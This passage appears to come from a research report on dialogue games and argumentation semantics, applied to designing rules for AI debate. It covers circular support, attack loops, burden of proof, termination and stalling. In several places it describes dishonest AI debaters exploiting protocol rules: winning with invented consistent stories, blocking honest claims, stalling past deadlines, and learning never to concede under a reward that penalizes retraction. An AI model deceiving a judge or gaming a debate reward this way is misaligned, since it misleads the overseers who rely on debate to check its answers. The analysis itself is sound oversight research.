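Yuan and colleagues responded with a new game, DE. It divides each player's store into statements the player has asserted and statements by the other player that they have not objected to. Players may challenge only what the other has asserted, and may repeat a shared commitment in answer to a question or a challenge.

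DE no longer records challenges. It allows an answer to a challenge if the challenger is already committed to it, if it follows in one step from the challenger's commitments, or if it has never been in the challenger's commitment store. Suppose Simon asserts P, Chris asks why, Simon answers R, and Chris asks why again. DE allowed R because it was new to Chris. Simon can't now answer with P. It isn't new, because it entered Chris's store when Simon asserted it. Chris is no longer committed to it, because Chris's challenge removed it from the store, and nothing Chris accepts implies it.

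In three transcripts of DE, the programs made 146 legal moves, 11 of which answered a challenge with a reason. Seven of these reasons were new, three were statements that both players accepted, and one followed from the challenger's commitments. Yuan and colleagues found that none of the 11 begged the question, and they agreed with all three of the referee's rulings that a program had begged the question. Unfair demands to resolve contradictions still occurred, however. One program, Simon, also defended the claim that scientific techniques will guarantee the success of justice by saying that murderers should receive capital punishment. The rules don't test whether a reason is relevant, though the other player can challenge its link to the claim.

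This is a clear improvement on DC, but the test was small, and its standard was lenient because Yuan and colleagues assumed that using a statement both players accept never begs the question. The four-step dialogue relies on such a statement, and DE would allow a version of it. Black asserts that the patch is safe, White asks why, and Black cites the tests. White agrees and later asks why the tests are adequate. Black can then cite the safety of the patch, because White is now committed to it. Anyone who shares Walton's view will see nothing wrong with this, but DE's rules don't ensure that accepted claims have independent support.

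DE also assumes that the referee can tell whether a statement has appeared before, which was easy because Simon and Chris chose their statements from a fixed list. People find it hard to keep track of commitments even in a short debate. Moore and Hobbes had volunteers debate capital punishment under the rules of DC and then asked them what each store contained. The volunteers had broken few rules, but none reported the stores accurately. The software's designers added a window that displays both stores. A judge of AI debates would probably need something similar.

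### Debaters that concede and withdraw

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) argues that commitments are critical to AI debate, because consistency should usually favour the debater who describes the world truthfully. It calls for explicit rules on how each argument changes a debater's commitments. The history of Hamblin's and Mackenzie's games suggests that the rules for withdrawing commitments will be the hardest to get right.

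Language models can now do some of the work of tracking debaters' moves and commitments. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 political debates among 13 people and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all now old models. Debaters wrote in ordinary language, and a model classified each sentence as a claim, a challenge, a concession, a retraction or another kind of move. A model also decided whether two differently worded statements expressed the same commitment. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own, and a debate without a winner after 40 turns was a draw.

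Crowdworkers who read excerpts found all nine AI systems more persuasive than any of the people, but a person came first when the researchers counted wins under the rules of the game. The second ranking needs caution because each AI debater judged for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that lost it the game. Robinson and colleagues warn that some models may admit defeat more readily than others. If a training reward used this rule, debaters would learn never to concede, whatever the evidence. A rule that penalizes retractions therefore punishes honest correction, but without a penalty debaters can argue in circles, as in the four-step dialogue.

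How often such circles would occur depends on who plays White. In a zero-sum debate, the opponent gains nothing by agreeing that the patch is safe, so it would rarely help Black to complete the circle. An AI judge that asks questions and revises its opinion during the debate would be more likely to do so. Models in cooperative settings can behave this way. *MADIAVE* (2025), which had models debate attributes of products, such as the shape of a pendant, found that the models tended to accept each other's feedback and often agreed within one or two rounds. Some debates never settled because one or both models kept changing their answers.

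A protocol could deal with this by keeping two records. The commitment stores would list what each party currently accepts, and parties could freely withdraw claims from them. A separate log would keep every reason anyone had offered, including reasons that relied on claims since withdrawn. In the four-step dialogue, the log would show that B was offered for A and A for B, and White's store would contain both claims. A checker could then ask White what else supports either claim. The circle is harmless if White can cite the audit. Otherwise, both claims should go back into dispute, but penalising Black would be hard to justify because Black used only statements that White had already accepted.

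## Which side should lose when arguments attack each other in a loop?

The games of Hamblin and Mackenzie deal with a player who uses a claim to support itself. Neither debater does that in the two-logs example. Each relies on a log containing evidence that the other's log is corrupt, so each can answer the other for as long as the debate lasts. A rule that stops the exchange therefore also affects what the judge concludes.

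### What the grounded and preferred definitions accept

Dung's argumentation frameworks record only which arguments attack which, not what the arguments are about. A *semantics* is a rule for choosing which sets of arguments a reasonable person could accept. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, sets out the main ones for finite frameworks, using these definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member.
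- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A framework can have several.
- The *grounded extension* is what remains after the most cautious procedure. Accept every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and continue until there is nothing to add. Each framework has exactly one, which may be empty.

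In the two-logs example, the set containing only log A is conflict-free, and it defends log A because log A attacks its only attacker, log B. The set is therefore admissible, and so is the set containing only log B. Because the logs conflict, no admissible set contains both, so each of these sets is a preferred extension. The grounded extension is empty because the procedure starts from unattacked arguments, and there are none here. A judge may therefore accept either log under the preferred semantics, but neither under the grounded semantics.

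Now suppose three logs form a ring, where log A contains evidence against log B, log B against log C, and log C against log A. Any two conflict, and none attacks its own attacker. For example, log C attacks log A, but log A attacks only log B. Only the empty set is admissible, so neither semantics accepts any of the logs. With four logs in a ring, logs A and C defend each other, as do logs B and D, so there are again two preferred extensions. The preferred semantics therefore treats rings of odd and even length differently, which seems a strange way to assess evidence. The grounded semantics accepts nothing in any of these rings.

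### One loop, two winners

Caminada describes a game in which a defender wins if and only if the argument at stake belongs to some preferred extension. The defender starts by accepting that argument. The questioner names one of its attackers and asks why the defender rejects it, and the defender must reply with an argument that attacks the one named. The questioner can return to any of the defender's earlier arguments, but may not ask the same question twice, because the defender has already answered it. The defender may repeat an answer, since one argument can deal with several attackers. The questioner wins by getting the defender to accept and reject the same argument, or by asking a question that the defender can't answer. The defender wins when the questioner runs out of questions.

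The standard grounded game has the opposite rule on repetition, so only the questioner may repeat arguments. Each player attacks the other's latest argument, and a player who cannot move loses. Here is what happens in each game when the defender starts with log A.

| Move | Preferred game | Standard grounded game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defender puts forward log A. | The defender puts forward log A. |
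| 2 | The questioner attacks it with log B. | The questioner attacks it with log B. |
| 3 | The defender answers with log A again. | The defender may not use log A again and has no other answer. |
| 4 | The questioner may not use log B again and has no other question. | |
| Winner | Defender | Questioner |

The games have other differences, but none of them affects this exchange. The repetition rule alone decides who wins.

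Some such rule is necessary. *A Principle-based Framework for Analyzing Dialogue Game-based Semantics* (Soto, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-argument loop to show that a game without restrictions never reaches a conclusion. Forbidding both players to repeat themselves would still favour one side, because the defender of log A would be the first to need a repetition and would therefore lose.

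A rule on repetition therefore assigns the burden of proof. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, explain that the grounded semantics sets the highest burden because the defence of an argument must eventually rely on something other than that argument. In the preferred game, the defender only needs a position that survives questioning, and may repeat the original argument to defend it. Caminada describes the preferred game as testing whether at least one reasonable position includes the argument, and the grounded game as testing whether every reasonable position does.

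Permission to repeat doesn't help the defender in the ring of three. The defender accepts log A, the questioner asks about log C, and the defender answers with log B. The questioner then points out that accepting log B means rejecting its attacker, log A. This contradicts the defender's opening move, so the defender loses. In a ring of four, the defender returns to log A without a contradiction. Odd rings are treated differently from even ones because going round an odd ring forces the defender to accept two arguments that conflict.

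### Where to put the burden in an AI debate

Each of these games has one defender, but in an AI debate both sides defend an answer. If a judge plays the grounded game once for each log, both logs fail. If the judge plays the preferred game once for each, both succeed, even though the judge can't consistently accept both. If a protocol tests only one of the two claims, whoever chooses which claim to test determines the winner.

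Dishonest debaters could exploit either rule. Under the preferred rule, a debater can win with an invented story as long as it is consistent and includes a reply to each objection. Under the grounded rule, a debater can block an honest claim with a counter-argument of the form "your evidence is corrupt, according to mine". The honest debater then needs independent evidence, which may not exist. The better rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a judge is deciding whether to wipe a server based on log A, the debater relying on log A should probably have the burden of proof. Soto and colleagues similarly suggest that rules favouring the opposition suit applications that need cautious conclusions, but note that an agent may refuse to play a game it considers unfair.

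Soto and colleagues compare four such games. One of them, from a programming system for defeasible reasoning, has identical rules for both sides. They show that these rules can lead the game to accept a claim while rejecting the argument that defends it. Suppose someone claims that the intruder came on Monday, log B is evidence against this, and logs A and B attack each other as before. The defender claims Monday, the opponent replies with log B, and the defender replies with log A. The opponent may not repeat log B, so the defender wins and the game accepts the Monday claim. But if the same game is about log A itself, the opponent replies with log B, the defender may not repeat log A, and the game rejects log A. Soto and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in the grounded or preferred game, where every argument in a successful defence is itself acceptable.

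### Counting the steps to an unattacked argument

A judge using the grounded semantics needs to know whether a defence depends on itself. *Strong admissibility* rules out such defences. A set of arguments is strongly admissible if, for each member, some of the other members defend it and themselves form a strongly admissible set. The empty set qualifies trivially, but the set containing only log A does not, because it has no other member to defend log A. The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, so a judge can show that an argument belongs to it by finding any strongly admissible set that contains the argument, even a much smaller one.

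Caminada, in *Strong Admissibility Revisited*, gives a way to check this with numbers. Someone first marks arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided, so that every attacker of an accepted argument is rejected and every rejected argument has an accepted attacker. Each accepted or rejected argument then gets a *min-max number*:

- An accepted argument's number is one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers.
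- A rejected argument's number is one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers.

The rule for accepted arguments uses the highest number because a defence must deal with every attacker, while the rule for rejected arguments uses the lowest because one good refutation is enough.

Suppose first that log B contains evidence against log A, but log A contains nothing about log B. A maintenance record shows that the disk holding log B had failed, and nobody disputes the record. The record gets the number 1, log B gets 2 and log A gets 3. The judge can see from each number how far the argument is from one that nobody attacks.

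If a debater accepts log A and rejects log B in the original loop, without the maintenance record, each log's number must be one more than the other's. No finite numbers can satisfy this, so both logs get infinity. A program numbers the unattacked arguments first, works outwards from them, and assigns infinity to any argument it never reaches. A set of accepted arguments is strongly admissible if this numbering contains no infinities.

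An infinite value marks a defence that depends on itself, and a loop in the graph doesn't always produce one. If we put the maintenance record back while both logs still attack each other, the record gets 1, log B gets 2 because the record refutes it, and log A gets 3. Log A's value is finite because the record now defends it against log B, so its defence no longer depends on its own attack.

The value also depends on the defence, so a good argument can get a bad value if it is defended badly. If a debater ignores the record and defends log A only by using it to attack log B, both logs get infinity again, even though log A is in the grounded extension. Finite values can also vary with the defence. In one of Caminada's examples, the same argument gets 5 under one defence and 3 under another. A lower number means a shorter route to an unattacked argument, but not necessarily stronger evidence.

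A finite number also doesn't mean that an argument is true. It means that the defence ends in arguments that nobody has attacked, which may be false claims that the opponent overlooked or had no room to dispute. The guarantee depends on the graph being accurate, since one missing attack can turn an infinite value into a finite one.

The numbers may not reveal circular support. In the patch example, the claims about the patch, its tests and the model that wrote them support one another in a ring. If the graph contains these three claims and no attacks, each claim gets 1, as if it were beyond dispute.

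The result changes if the graph also contains the opponent's doubts. Each claim is attacked by a doubt, which the debater attacks with another claim. The tests attack the doubt about the patch, the model attacks the doubt about the tests, and the patch attacks the doubt about the model. The circular support is now an attack loop of six arguments. The three claims form an admissible set, so the debater would win the preferred game by returning to the claim that the patch is safe. But all six numbers are infinite, and the debater would lose the standard grounded game.

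If there is also an undisputed independent audit showing that the patch is safe, the numbers become finite:

| Argument | Min-max number |
|---|---|
| The audit | 1 |
| Doubt about the patch | 2 |
| The patch is safe | 3 |
| Doubt about the model | 4 |
| The model is reliable | 5 |
| Doubt about the tests | 6 |
| The tests are adequate | 7 |

This agrees with the earlier verdict that the audit makes the circle harmless but the tests add no further evidence, because their defence relies on the patch being safe. However, the result requires someone to record a challenge such as "why are the tests adequate?" as an attack, and a question is not obviously an argument against anything.

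### Loops as drawn games

A judge could also let the exchange repeat and call it a draw. In a *win-move game*, two players take turns moving along the arrows of a graph, and a player who cannot move loses. *Logica-TGD* (2025) expresses the solution as a single logical rule:

win(x) if move(x, y) and not win(y)

A position is won if the player can move to a position that is not won for the opponent. Ludäscher, Bowers and Xia point out in *Games, Queries, and Argumentation Frameworks* that Dung used the same rule, with different names, to find defeated arguments. Reversing the arrows of an attack graph turns it into a win-move game, in which players move from an argument to one of its attackers. The first player claims that the starting argument is defeated. A won position is then a defeated argument, a lost position is an accepted argument, and a drawn position is an undecided one.

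With the maintenance record, a player who starts at log B moves to the record and wins because the opponent has no move left, so log B is defeated. A player who starts at log A can only move to log B. The opponent then moves to the record and wins, so log A is accepted. Without the record, play alternates between the logs forever. Ludäscher and colleagues give a drawn position an infinite length because neither player can force a win, but both can avoid losing by repeating moves. For won and lost positions, the length is one less than the argument's min-max number in the full grounded solution.

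The win-move game's result matches the grounded semantics, but the game has no rule on repetition. It leaves undecided cases without a loser, whereas in the standard grounded game the questioner wins them. Leaving them undecided may describe the evidence better, and it lets a judge distinguish claims the opponent refuted from claims left unresolved.

A judge who has to pick a winner can't make this distinction. *Logica-TGD* notes that a method allowing only true and false may give several solutions to a win-move game, or none. It gives two solutions for the two logs, with a different log winning in each, and none for the ring of three. The method needs a third value, undefined, to get the right answer.

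A draw can also help show what further evidence to look for. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) matches an undefined answer to a database query with a drawn position, in a graph that contains both fixed moves and moves that may or may not be present. The maintenance record in the two-logs example similarly adds a move from log B to a position from which nobody can move. A judge could ask both debaters for such evidence before declaring a draw.

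### Keeping the game short

In the standard grounded game, a single win for the defender does not prove that an argument is in the grounded extension. In an example of Caminada's, an argument has two attackers, only one of which can be refuted. If the questioner chooses that one, the defender wins even though the argument is not in the grounded extension. To prove that an argument is in the extension, the defender needs a winning strategy, which is a tree containing a successful reply to every possible attack. A debate transcript shows only one branch of that tree, and a weak opponent may have chosen the branch badly.

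Caminada, in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)*, presents the *grounded discussion game*, in which one victory is enough. It has four kinds of move:

- The defender says that an argument has to be the case.
- The opponent says that an attacker can be the case, or at least that nobody has ruled it out.
- The opponent concedes an argument after retracting all its attackers.
- The opponent retracts an attacker after conceding an argument against it.

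With the maintenance record available, the defender says that log A has to be the case, and the opponent replies that log B can be the case. The defender answers with the record. Nothing attacks the record, so the opponent concedes it, retracts log B and concedes log A, and the defender wins in six moves.

Without the record, the defender can only answer log B with log A. The game ends when either player's argument is repeated, and the defender loses because the burden of proof includes keeping the discussion from going in circles. A defender who has the record but answers with log A loses this way too. To avoid this, the defender can always choose the available answer with the lowest min-max number. The record's number is 1 and log A's is 3, so the defender picks the record. Caminada proves that this strategy wins for every argument in the grounded extension, whatever the opponent does.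 In an earlier version of the game, the defender sometimes needed the opponent's cooperation to win, which would be a serious flaw in a contest between AI systems.

The grounded discussion game can also be much shorter than a tree. In Caminada's example, argument A is at stake and an unattacked argument D ultimately defends it. Between them are n layers of two arguments each, where n is odd. Each of the defender's arguments in these layers has two attackers, and both lead to the same two arguments further on. In a tree, the defender has to deal with those arguments again in each branch, so the number of branches doubles with every two layers, to a total of 2^((n+1)/2). The game needs two moves for each argument, one to introduce it and one to concede or retract it, which makes 4n + 4 moves.

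| Layers (n) | Arguments | Branches in the tree | Arguments in the tree, counting repeats | Moves in the grounded discussion game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 29 | 24 |
| 21 | 44 | 2,048 | 8,189 | 88 |
| 41 | 84 | 2,097,152 | 8,388,605 | 168 |

The tree is slightly smaller for three layers, but it soon becomes too large for any judge to read. The discussion game stays short because once the opponent retracts an attacker, the defender never has to refute it again. In Woods and Walton's terms, concessions and retractions are cumulative. This is safe when the graph is fixed and complete. In a real debate, however, a new argument may give the opponent a good reason to revive an attack, and a protocol would then have to reopen everything that depended on its retraction.

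Even a linear game can be longer than it needs to be, because an argument may have several defences of different sizes. Checking whether a defence is strongly admissible is easy, but Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, report that it is hard to find the smallest one, or even one guaranteed to be within a fixed multiple of the smallest size. Their method builds a defence outwards from the unattacked arguments, then removes the parts the defence doesn't need. In their tests, the resulting defences were only marginally larger than the smallest possible, and the method took about a tenth of the time of an existing exact method. So finding a short defence is probably not the main obstacle to using these games, provided that someone has already drawn the graph.

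A shorter exchange can be less useful to a judge. In one version of the preferred game, the questioner may not use any argument that the defender's earlier arguments attack. Log A attacks log B, so the questioner cannot use log B, and the defender of log A wins at once. Modgil and Caminada warn that such shortcuts can reduce a game's value as an explanation. Here, the judge would not learn that log B contains evidence against log A.

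*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that presents the grounded discussion game in ordinary English. A language model helps users write arguments as formal rules, and a conventional program works out which conclusions to accept. One built-in case is a lawsuit over who owned a baseball, with 77 arguments and 24 attacks. When undecided arguments attack each other, the tool reports a cycle, so the user can see that the disagreement is unresolved.

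The user can then try to break the cycle by giving one side's rules priority. This works when two arguments have contradictory conclusions, because an attack on a conclusion fails if the attacker is weaker. If the logs only disagreed about the date of an intrusion, with log A recording it on Monday and log B on Tuesday, a user with good reason to trust log A more could settle the matter this way. But in Bowers and colleagues' system, an attack on the link between evidence and conclusion succeeds whatever the priorities. Evidence that a log is corrupt is an attack of this kind, because it gives a reason not to infer anything from the log. Ranking log A above log B would therefore leave the two-logs loop in place, and the judge would still need something like the maintenance record.

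## What makes an argument game end, and which moves count as stalling?

An argument game must end if there are finitely many arguments and at least one player may not repeat any. The players take turns, so the game stops when that player runs out of arguments. Having finitely many arguments also makes it easy to work out which ones the grounded semantics accepts. Andrews and San Mauro (2025) point out in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* that, with n arguments, the procedure that starts from unattacked arguments and works outwards stops within n steps.

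A dialogue that is guaranteed to end may still end badly. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) presents Dialectical Reconciliation, a system in which an AI agent explains something to a human user. The paper proves that every such dialogue ends and that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the user's recorded knowledge supports the point at issue once the AI agent's arguments are added to it. This guarantee of success suits an explanation, but in a contest it would mean that the same side always wins.

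The simple guarantee also assumes that somebody could list all the arguments before the game starts. Debaters usually build arguments from facts and rules as they go, and Andrews and San Mauro note that in ASPIC+, a formal system for building arguments this way, finitely many rules can generate infinitely many arguments. In the audited version of the patch example, a debater could start from the audit and go round the circle of patch, author and tests any number of times. If a system counts each chain as a separate argument, a ban on repeating arguments won't stop the debater, because each new argument is one lap longer than the last.

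### Arguments that never finish

A single argument can also be infinite. *ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures* gives an example in the form of a logic program, a list of rules that a computer can use to answer questions. Applied to the patch, the rules could mean:

- **a if not α.** The patch is safe if nobody can show that it is defective.
- **α if f(0).** The patch is defective if report 0 is reliable.
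- **f(n) if f(n + 1), for every n from 0 upwards.** Each report is reliable if the next one is.

SWI-Prolog, a system for running logic programs, never returns an answer when a user asks whether a or α is true. It accepts "not α" only after an attempt to prove α fails. Proving α requires proving f(0), which requires proving f(1), then f(2), and so on without end, so the attempt neither succeeds nor fails.

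The paper represents this endless attempt as an infinite argument for α. The infinite argument can't support its conclusion, because Prolog never accepts α, but it can block an opposing argument, because Prolog never accepts a. An argument that attacks itself has the same two properties, so the paper treats every infinite argument as attacking itself. An acceptable set must be free of conflict, so it can't contain such an argument. But the infinite argument still attacks the argument for a, and nothing else in the program attacks the infinite argument, so the argument for a has no acceptable defence.

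This describes a stuck program well, but it would be a lenient rule for debaters, because an opponent with an endless supply of reports could block the claim that the patch is safe without ever establishing anything. Logic programming usually handles circular support by accepting only what the rules force. Under that convention we would reject α and accept a, but to apply it here we have to know that the chain never ends, which is obvious from the rules but not from a transcript.

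The defender doesn't always have to wait for an endless argument to finish. Suppose that α has an extra condition, "not β", and that β is an established fact. For example, the patch might count as defective only if the vendor has not corrected a known fault, and the vendor has corrected it. SWI-Prolog now answers that a is true and α is false. It checks conditions in the order in which they are written, so it finds that "not β" fails before it starts on the reports. The paper's own dispute procedure reaches the same result in five moves:

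1. The defender argues for a, assuming "not α".
2. The opponent attacks this assumption by setting out to prove α.
3. The opponent replaces α with its two conditions, "not β" and f(0).
4. The defender attacks "not β" by setting out to prove β.
5. The defender completes this proof, because β is a fact.

The defender wins even though the opponent's argument is unfinished. An honest debater facing a long regress should therefore look for a weak assumption near its start.

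The same procedure must also handle repeated attacks. An earlier procedure for the preferred semantics used a filter that recorded the assumptions each player had attacked and prevented further attacks on them. Consider the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", which have the same structure as the two logs. The filter stops the opponent from attacking "not q" a second time, so the defender of p wins, as in the preferred game, but the grounded semantics accepts neither p nor q.

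The grounded procedure therefore has no filter, and with these two rules it can run forever. The defender never wins, but no rule makes the defender stop. Forbidding the defender to repeat an argument would end this dispute with the right result, but it would not help with the endless reports, because each one is new.

### Too many attackers to answer

A debate can also be endless when every argument in it is finite. The ω-groundedness paper describes a claim B and an endless list of arguments, A0, A1, A2 and so on. Each argument attacks the next, and every odd-numbered argument also attacks B.

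Nothing attacks A0, so it is acceptable, and it defeats A1. This makes A2 acceptable, which defeats A3, and the pattern continues down the list. Every attacker of B is therefore defeated, so B belongs to the grounded extension. But someone defending B would have to refute A1, A3, A5 and so on, and would never finish.

A0 has a min-max number of 1, A1 has 2, A2 has 3, and every other argument on the list also has a finite number. B's number should be one more than the highest number among its attackers, but their numbers are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with no highest. B therefore has no finite number, even though the graph contains no loop. So in an infinite framework, a judge can't treat the lack of a finite number as proof that a defence is circular.

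Logicians use the Greek letter ω for the stage that comes after all the finite ones. A framework is *ω-grounded* if the procedure accepts each argument in its grounded extension after some finite number of steps. The framework with B is not ω-grounded, because the procedure can accept B only after it has dealt with the whole infinite list.

The paper rules out such cases by requiring that only finitely many rules lead to any one sentence. An opponent may still build infinitely many arguments, but many of them will share their early steps, and the defender can refute all of those at once by refuting a shared step. The paper proves that, under this condition, any finite argument that has a defence has a finite one. It also proves that its dispute procedure is *sound*, meaning that the grounded semantics accepts every claim for which the defender wins, and *complete*, meaning that every claim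 the semantics accepts has some dispute that the defender wins.

This condition still permits an endless regress. In the example about reports, exactly one rule leads to each sentence, so the rules satisfy the condition even though the chain never ends. The proofs also assume that both players know a fixed set of rules from the start. According to the paper, nobody had studied whether more general games, in which players introduce rules during the dialogue, were complete. AI debates resemble these games more closely, because debaters keep bringing in new reasons.

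A similar condition directly limits each argument to finitely many attackers. Dung's procedure for building the grounded extension had been proved correct only for frameworks that meet this condition. Caminada and Oren, in *Grounded Semantics and Infinitary Argumentation Frameworks*, observe that ASPIC+ can easily generate frameworks that break it, and weaken the condition so that the procedure covers more cases.

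### When only one answer is sure to arrive

A complete procedure may run forever even when each argument has finitely many attackers. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, study infinite frameworks in which a computer can produce the full, finite list of any argument's attackers. If the grounded semantics accepts an argument, it does so at some finite step, so a computer that checks the steps in order will eventually find the argument. If the semantics does not accept the argument, the computer may never stop checking.

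Xu and Luo show that no method can always tell whether the grounded extension is empty. Their proof turns any computer program into an argumentation framework with two arguments for each number of steps s. The first always attacks itself, and it also attacks the second unless the program stops within s steps. Nothing else attacks the second. The grounded extension is non-empty exactly when the program eventually stops, because some argument is unattacked only in that case. A method that could always tell whether the extension is empty could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

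The preferred semantics has the opposite problem. If an argument belongs to no preferred extension, a search will eventually show this, because every attempt to defend the argument fails after finitely many steps, but the search may never confirm that an argument does belong to one.

These results suggest that the verdict on a debate that runs out of time should depend on the semantics. Under the grounded semantics, a claim should fail if nobody has established it by the deadline. Under the preferred semantics, a claim should stand if nobody has refuted it by then. Either verdict will be wrong if the decisive argument would have come after the deadline, so a dishonest debater would benefit from delay when attacking a claim under the grounded semantics and when defending one under the preferred semantics.

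If arguments can have infinitely many attackers, the procedure can need vastly more steps than in the example with B, where it needed one more after infinitely many. Andrews and San Mauro show that this can happen even in frameworks that a computer program can describe. Deciding what the grounded semantics accepts is one of the easier problems for finite frameworks, but here it is as hard as the other standard problems about infinite frameworks.

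### A test for stalling

Actual debates always stop eventually, so stalling is a more practical concern than debates that never end. *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, by McBurney and Parsons, lists the properties that rules for conversations between software agents should have. The rules should help a dialogue reach a normal end and avoid deadlocks or cycles of repeated moves. They should also discourage disruption, such as repeating the same move, but McBurney and Parsons accept that this can conflict with free expression and that the right balance depends on the application.

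They also want the rules to depend only on what participants visibly do, because a clever enough agent can fake any state of mind. This makes it hard to write a rule against stalling, since whether a move is stalling depends partly on why the participant made it. A protocol can instead be based on whether a move could affect the result.

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, develops a test for who is winning at each moment of a dialogue, because Prakken thinks proofs of termination have limited practical value. Players can learn new facts during a dialogue, so they rarely run out of arguments, and a "filibustering" player can question the premises of every new argument. If a player loses only by giving in, the best strategy may be to carry on until the other side gets tired.

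In Prakken's games, every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it. Asking for a reason and giving one in reply both count as attacks, while conceding or retracting a claim is a surrender. The opening claim and each attacking move have a *dialogical status* of "in" or "out". A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it, if nobody has attacked it, or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. The defender is currently winning if the opening claim is in.

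Here is how this works in a short debate about the patch.

| Move | Replies to | Status of the opening claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The defender claims that the patch is safe. | | In |
| 2. The opponent asks why. | Move 1 | Out |
| 3. The defender says that its tests are adequate. | Move 2 | In |
| 4. The opponent asks why the tests are adequate. | Move 3 | Out |
| 5. The defender cites an independent audit of the tests. | Move 4 | In |
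| 6. The opponent says that the patch is not safe, because it crashed a server. | Move 3 | Out |

The defender is now losing and has to reply. Suppose the defender ignores the crash and gives another reason to think the tests are adequate. This answers move 4, which the audit has already answered. The crash still counts against move 3, so the opening claim stays out.

Prakken's *relevance rule* forbids this reply. An attacking move is relevant only if it changes the status of the opening claim, and a surrender is relevant only if an attack at the same place would have changed that status. The defender could instead ask for evidence that the patch caused the crash, which would put the opponent's objection out and the opening claim back in. The defender could also answer move 2 with a new reason to think that the patch is safe. This would also put the opening claim back in, although the opponent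 could then raise the crash against the new reason.

The rule also prevents players from attacking a line of argument that the other side has abandoned, or a point that they themselves have already conceded. A program can apply it without inferring anyone's intentions, using only a record of which earlier move each move answers and whether it attacks or surrenders.

### What the relevance rule lets through

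The relevance rule catches evasion but not endless questioning. If the defender cites an audit, the opponent can ask why anyone should trust the auditor, then question whatever reason the defender gives. Each question changes the opening claim's status from "in" to "out" and each answer changes it back, so every move is relevant. Continuing also takes the opponent far less effort than the defender, because the opponent only has to ask "why?" each time.

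Circular support passes the test for the same reason. A debater who returns to the claim that the patch is safe answers the latest question, and so changes the status of the opening claim. Prakken leaves open how far a protocol should forbid circular reasoning, and points out that Mackenzie's ban on reusing a challenged claim does not work when players can give alternative replies. An attack loop also passes, because each time a debater cites log A or log B against the other, the citation answers a different move and reverses the result. Prakken notes that an endless sequence of attacks has two possible assignments of status, one with the odd-numbered moves in and one with the even-numbered moves in. The rules therefore don't determine a winner.

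If the judge stops such an exchange, whoever spoke last wins. Under the relevance rule, the losing player keeps the turn until the status of the opening claim changes, so each player is winning when their turn ends. Prakken's definition removes the reward for refusing to concede, but it makes the outcome depend more on when the debate stops.

The rule depends only on the structure of the debate. Prakken acknowledges that "you owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could therefore count as relevant, because it offers a reason in the right place. The opponent would have to use another turn to object that the reason doesn't support the claim.

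### What strict relevance costs

The relevance rule requires the turn to pass as soon as the speaker is winning, so a debater can't raise two separate objections in one turn. This is a problem when the parties can't reply to each other immediately, as in Prakken's example of parliamentary debate. It would also be a problem in an AI debate with only a few long turns, where an honest debater may have several objections and only one chance to raise them.

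Prakken proposes a weaker rule for such cases. A dialogue may contain several sets of moves that would each make a player the winner. Under the weaker rule, a move is relevant if it creates another such set for the speaker or removes one of the other player's. The opponent in the patch debate could then report the crash and a security flaw in the same turn, and the defender would have to answer both. The rule is fairer to a debater with two good objections, but it also helps one who wants to overwhelm the other side with weak ones.

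A strict relevance rule can even prevent an honest correction. Suppose the defender says the patch is safe because its tests are adequate and because it works on old servers. When asked about the tests, the defender says they ran on the old servers. The opponent questions this, so the defender offers a different reason, that the tests caught every bug engineers planted in the patch. The opponent then argues that the patch doesn't work on old servers, because the tests never ran there.

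The defender now wants to admit that the tests never ran on the old servers and argue that the patch works there anyway. But the defender is still committed to the earlier claim that they did run there. If the protocol requires consistent commitments, as one of Prakken's optional rules does, the defender must withdraw that claim before making the new argument. The relevance rule forbids this because the defender has already replaced the claim with another reason, so withdrawing it would not affect the result. Prakken uses a dialogue with this structure to show that a player can have a justified argument and no legal way to win with it. A protocol for AI debate should probably allow retractions at any time, even if they don't affect the result.

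Prakken also proves that the current winner can match what the grounded semantics accepts. The defender is then winning exactly when the arguments successfully defended so far justify the opening claim. The result assumes that the dialogue is finite, that nobody has surrendered anything, and that the players have made every relevant counter-argument their statements imply, though real debaters will often miss some. Prakken warns that self-interested software may explore every possibility to avoid losing, whereas human players can usually be trusted to follow conventions such as not challenging too much.

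### Limits on repeated challenges

A protocol can also limit how often players may challenge the same statement. Dialogical logic, which Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed, tests logical formulas by having a proponent defend them against an opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), the proponent states a formula, and then each player chooses a positive whole number called a *repetition rank*. A player with rank 3 may challenge the same statement at most three times. Players may answer only the latest unanswered challenge, and may answer each challenge only once.

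These limits ensure that every play ends. A high rank usually brings little advantage, because a player who can answer a challenge once can answer it again in the same way. Unlike a complete ban on repetition, a rank of 2 or 3 in an ordinary debate would let a debater repeat a question that someone was avoiding, but not indefinitely.

Repetition ranks would not stop an endless regress. In dialogical logic, each challenge breaks a formula into simpler parts, so there is less left to discuss. A player who challenges "P and Q", for instance, picks one of the two and asks the other player to assert it. In an AI debate, a debater can answer a challenge with a new claim, and the limit on repetition would start again for that claim.

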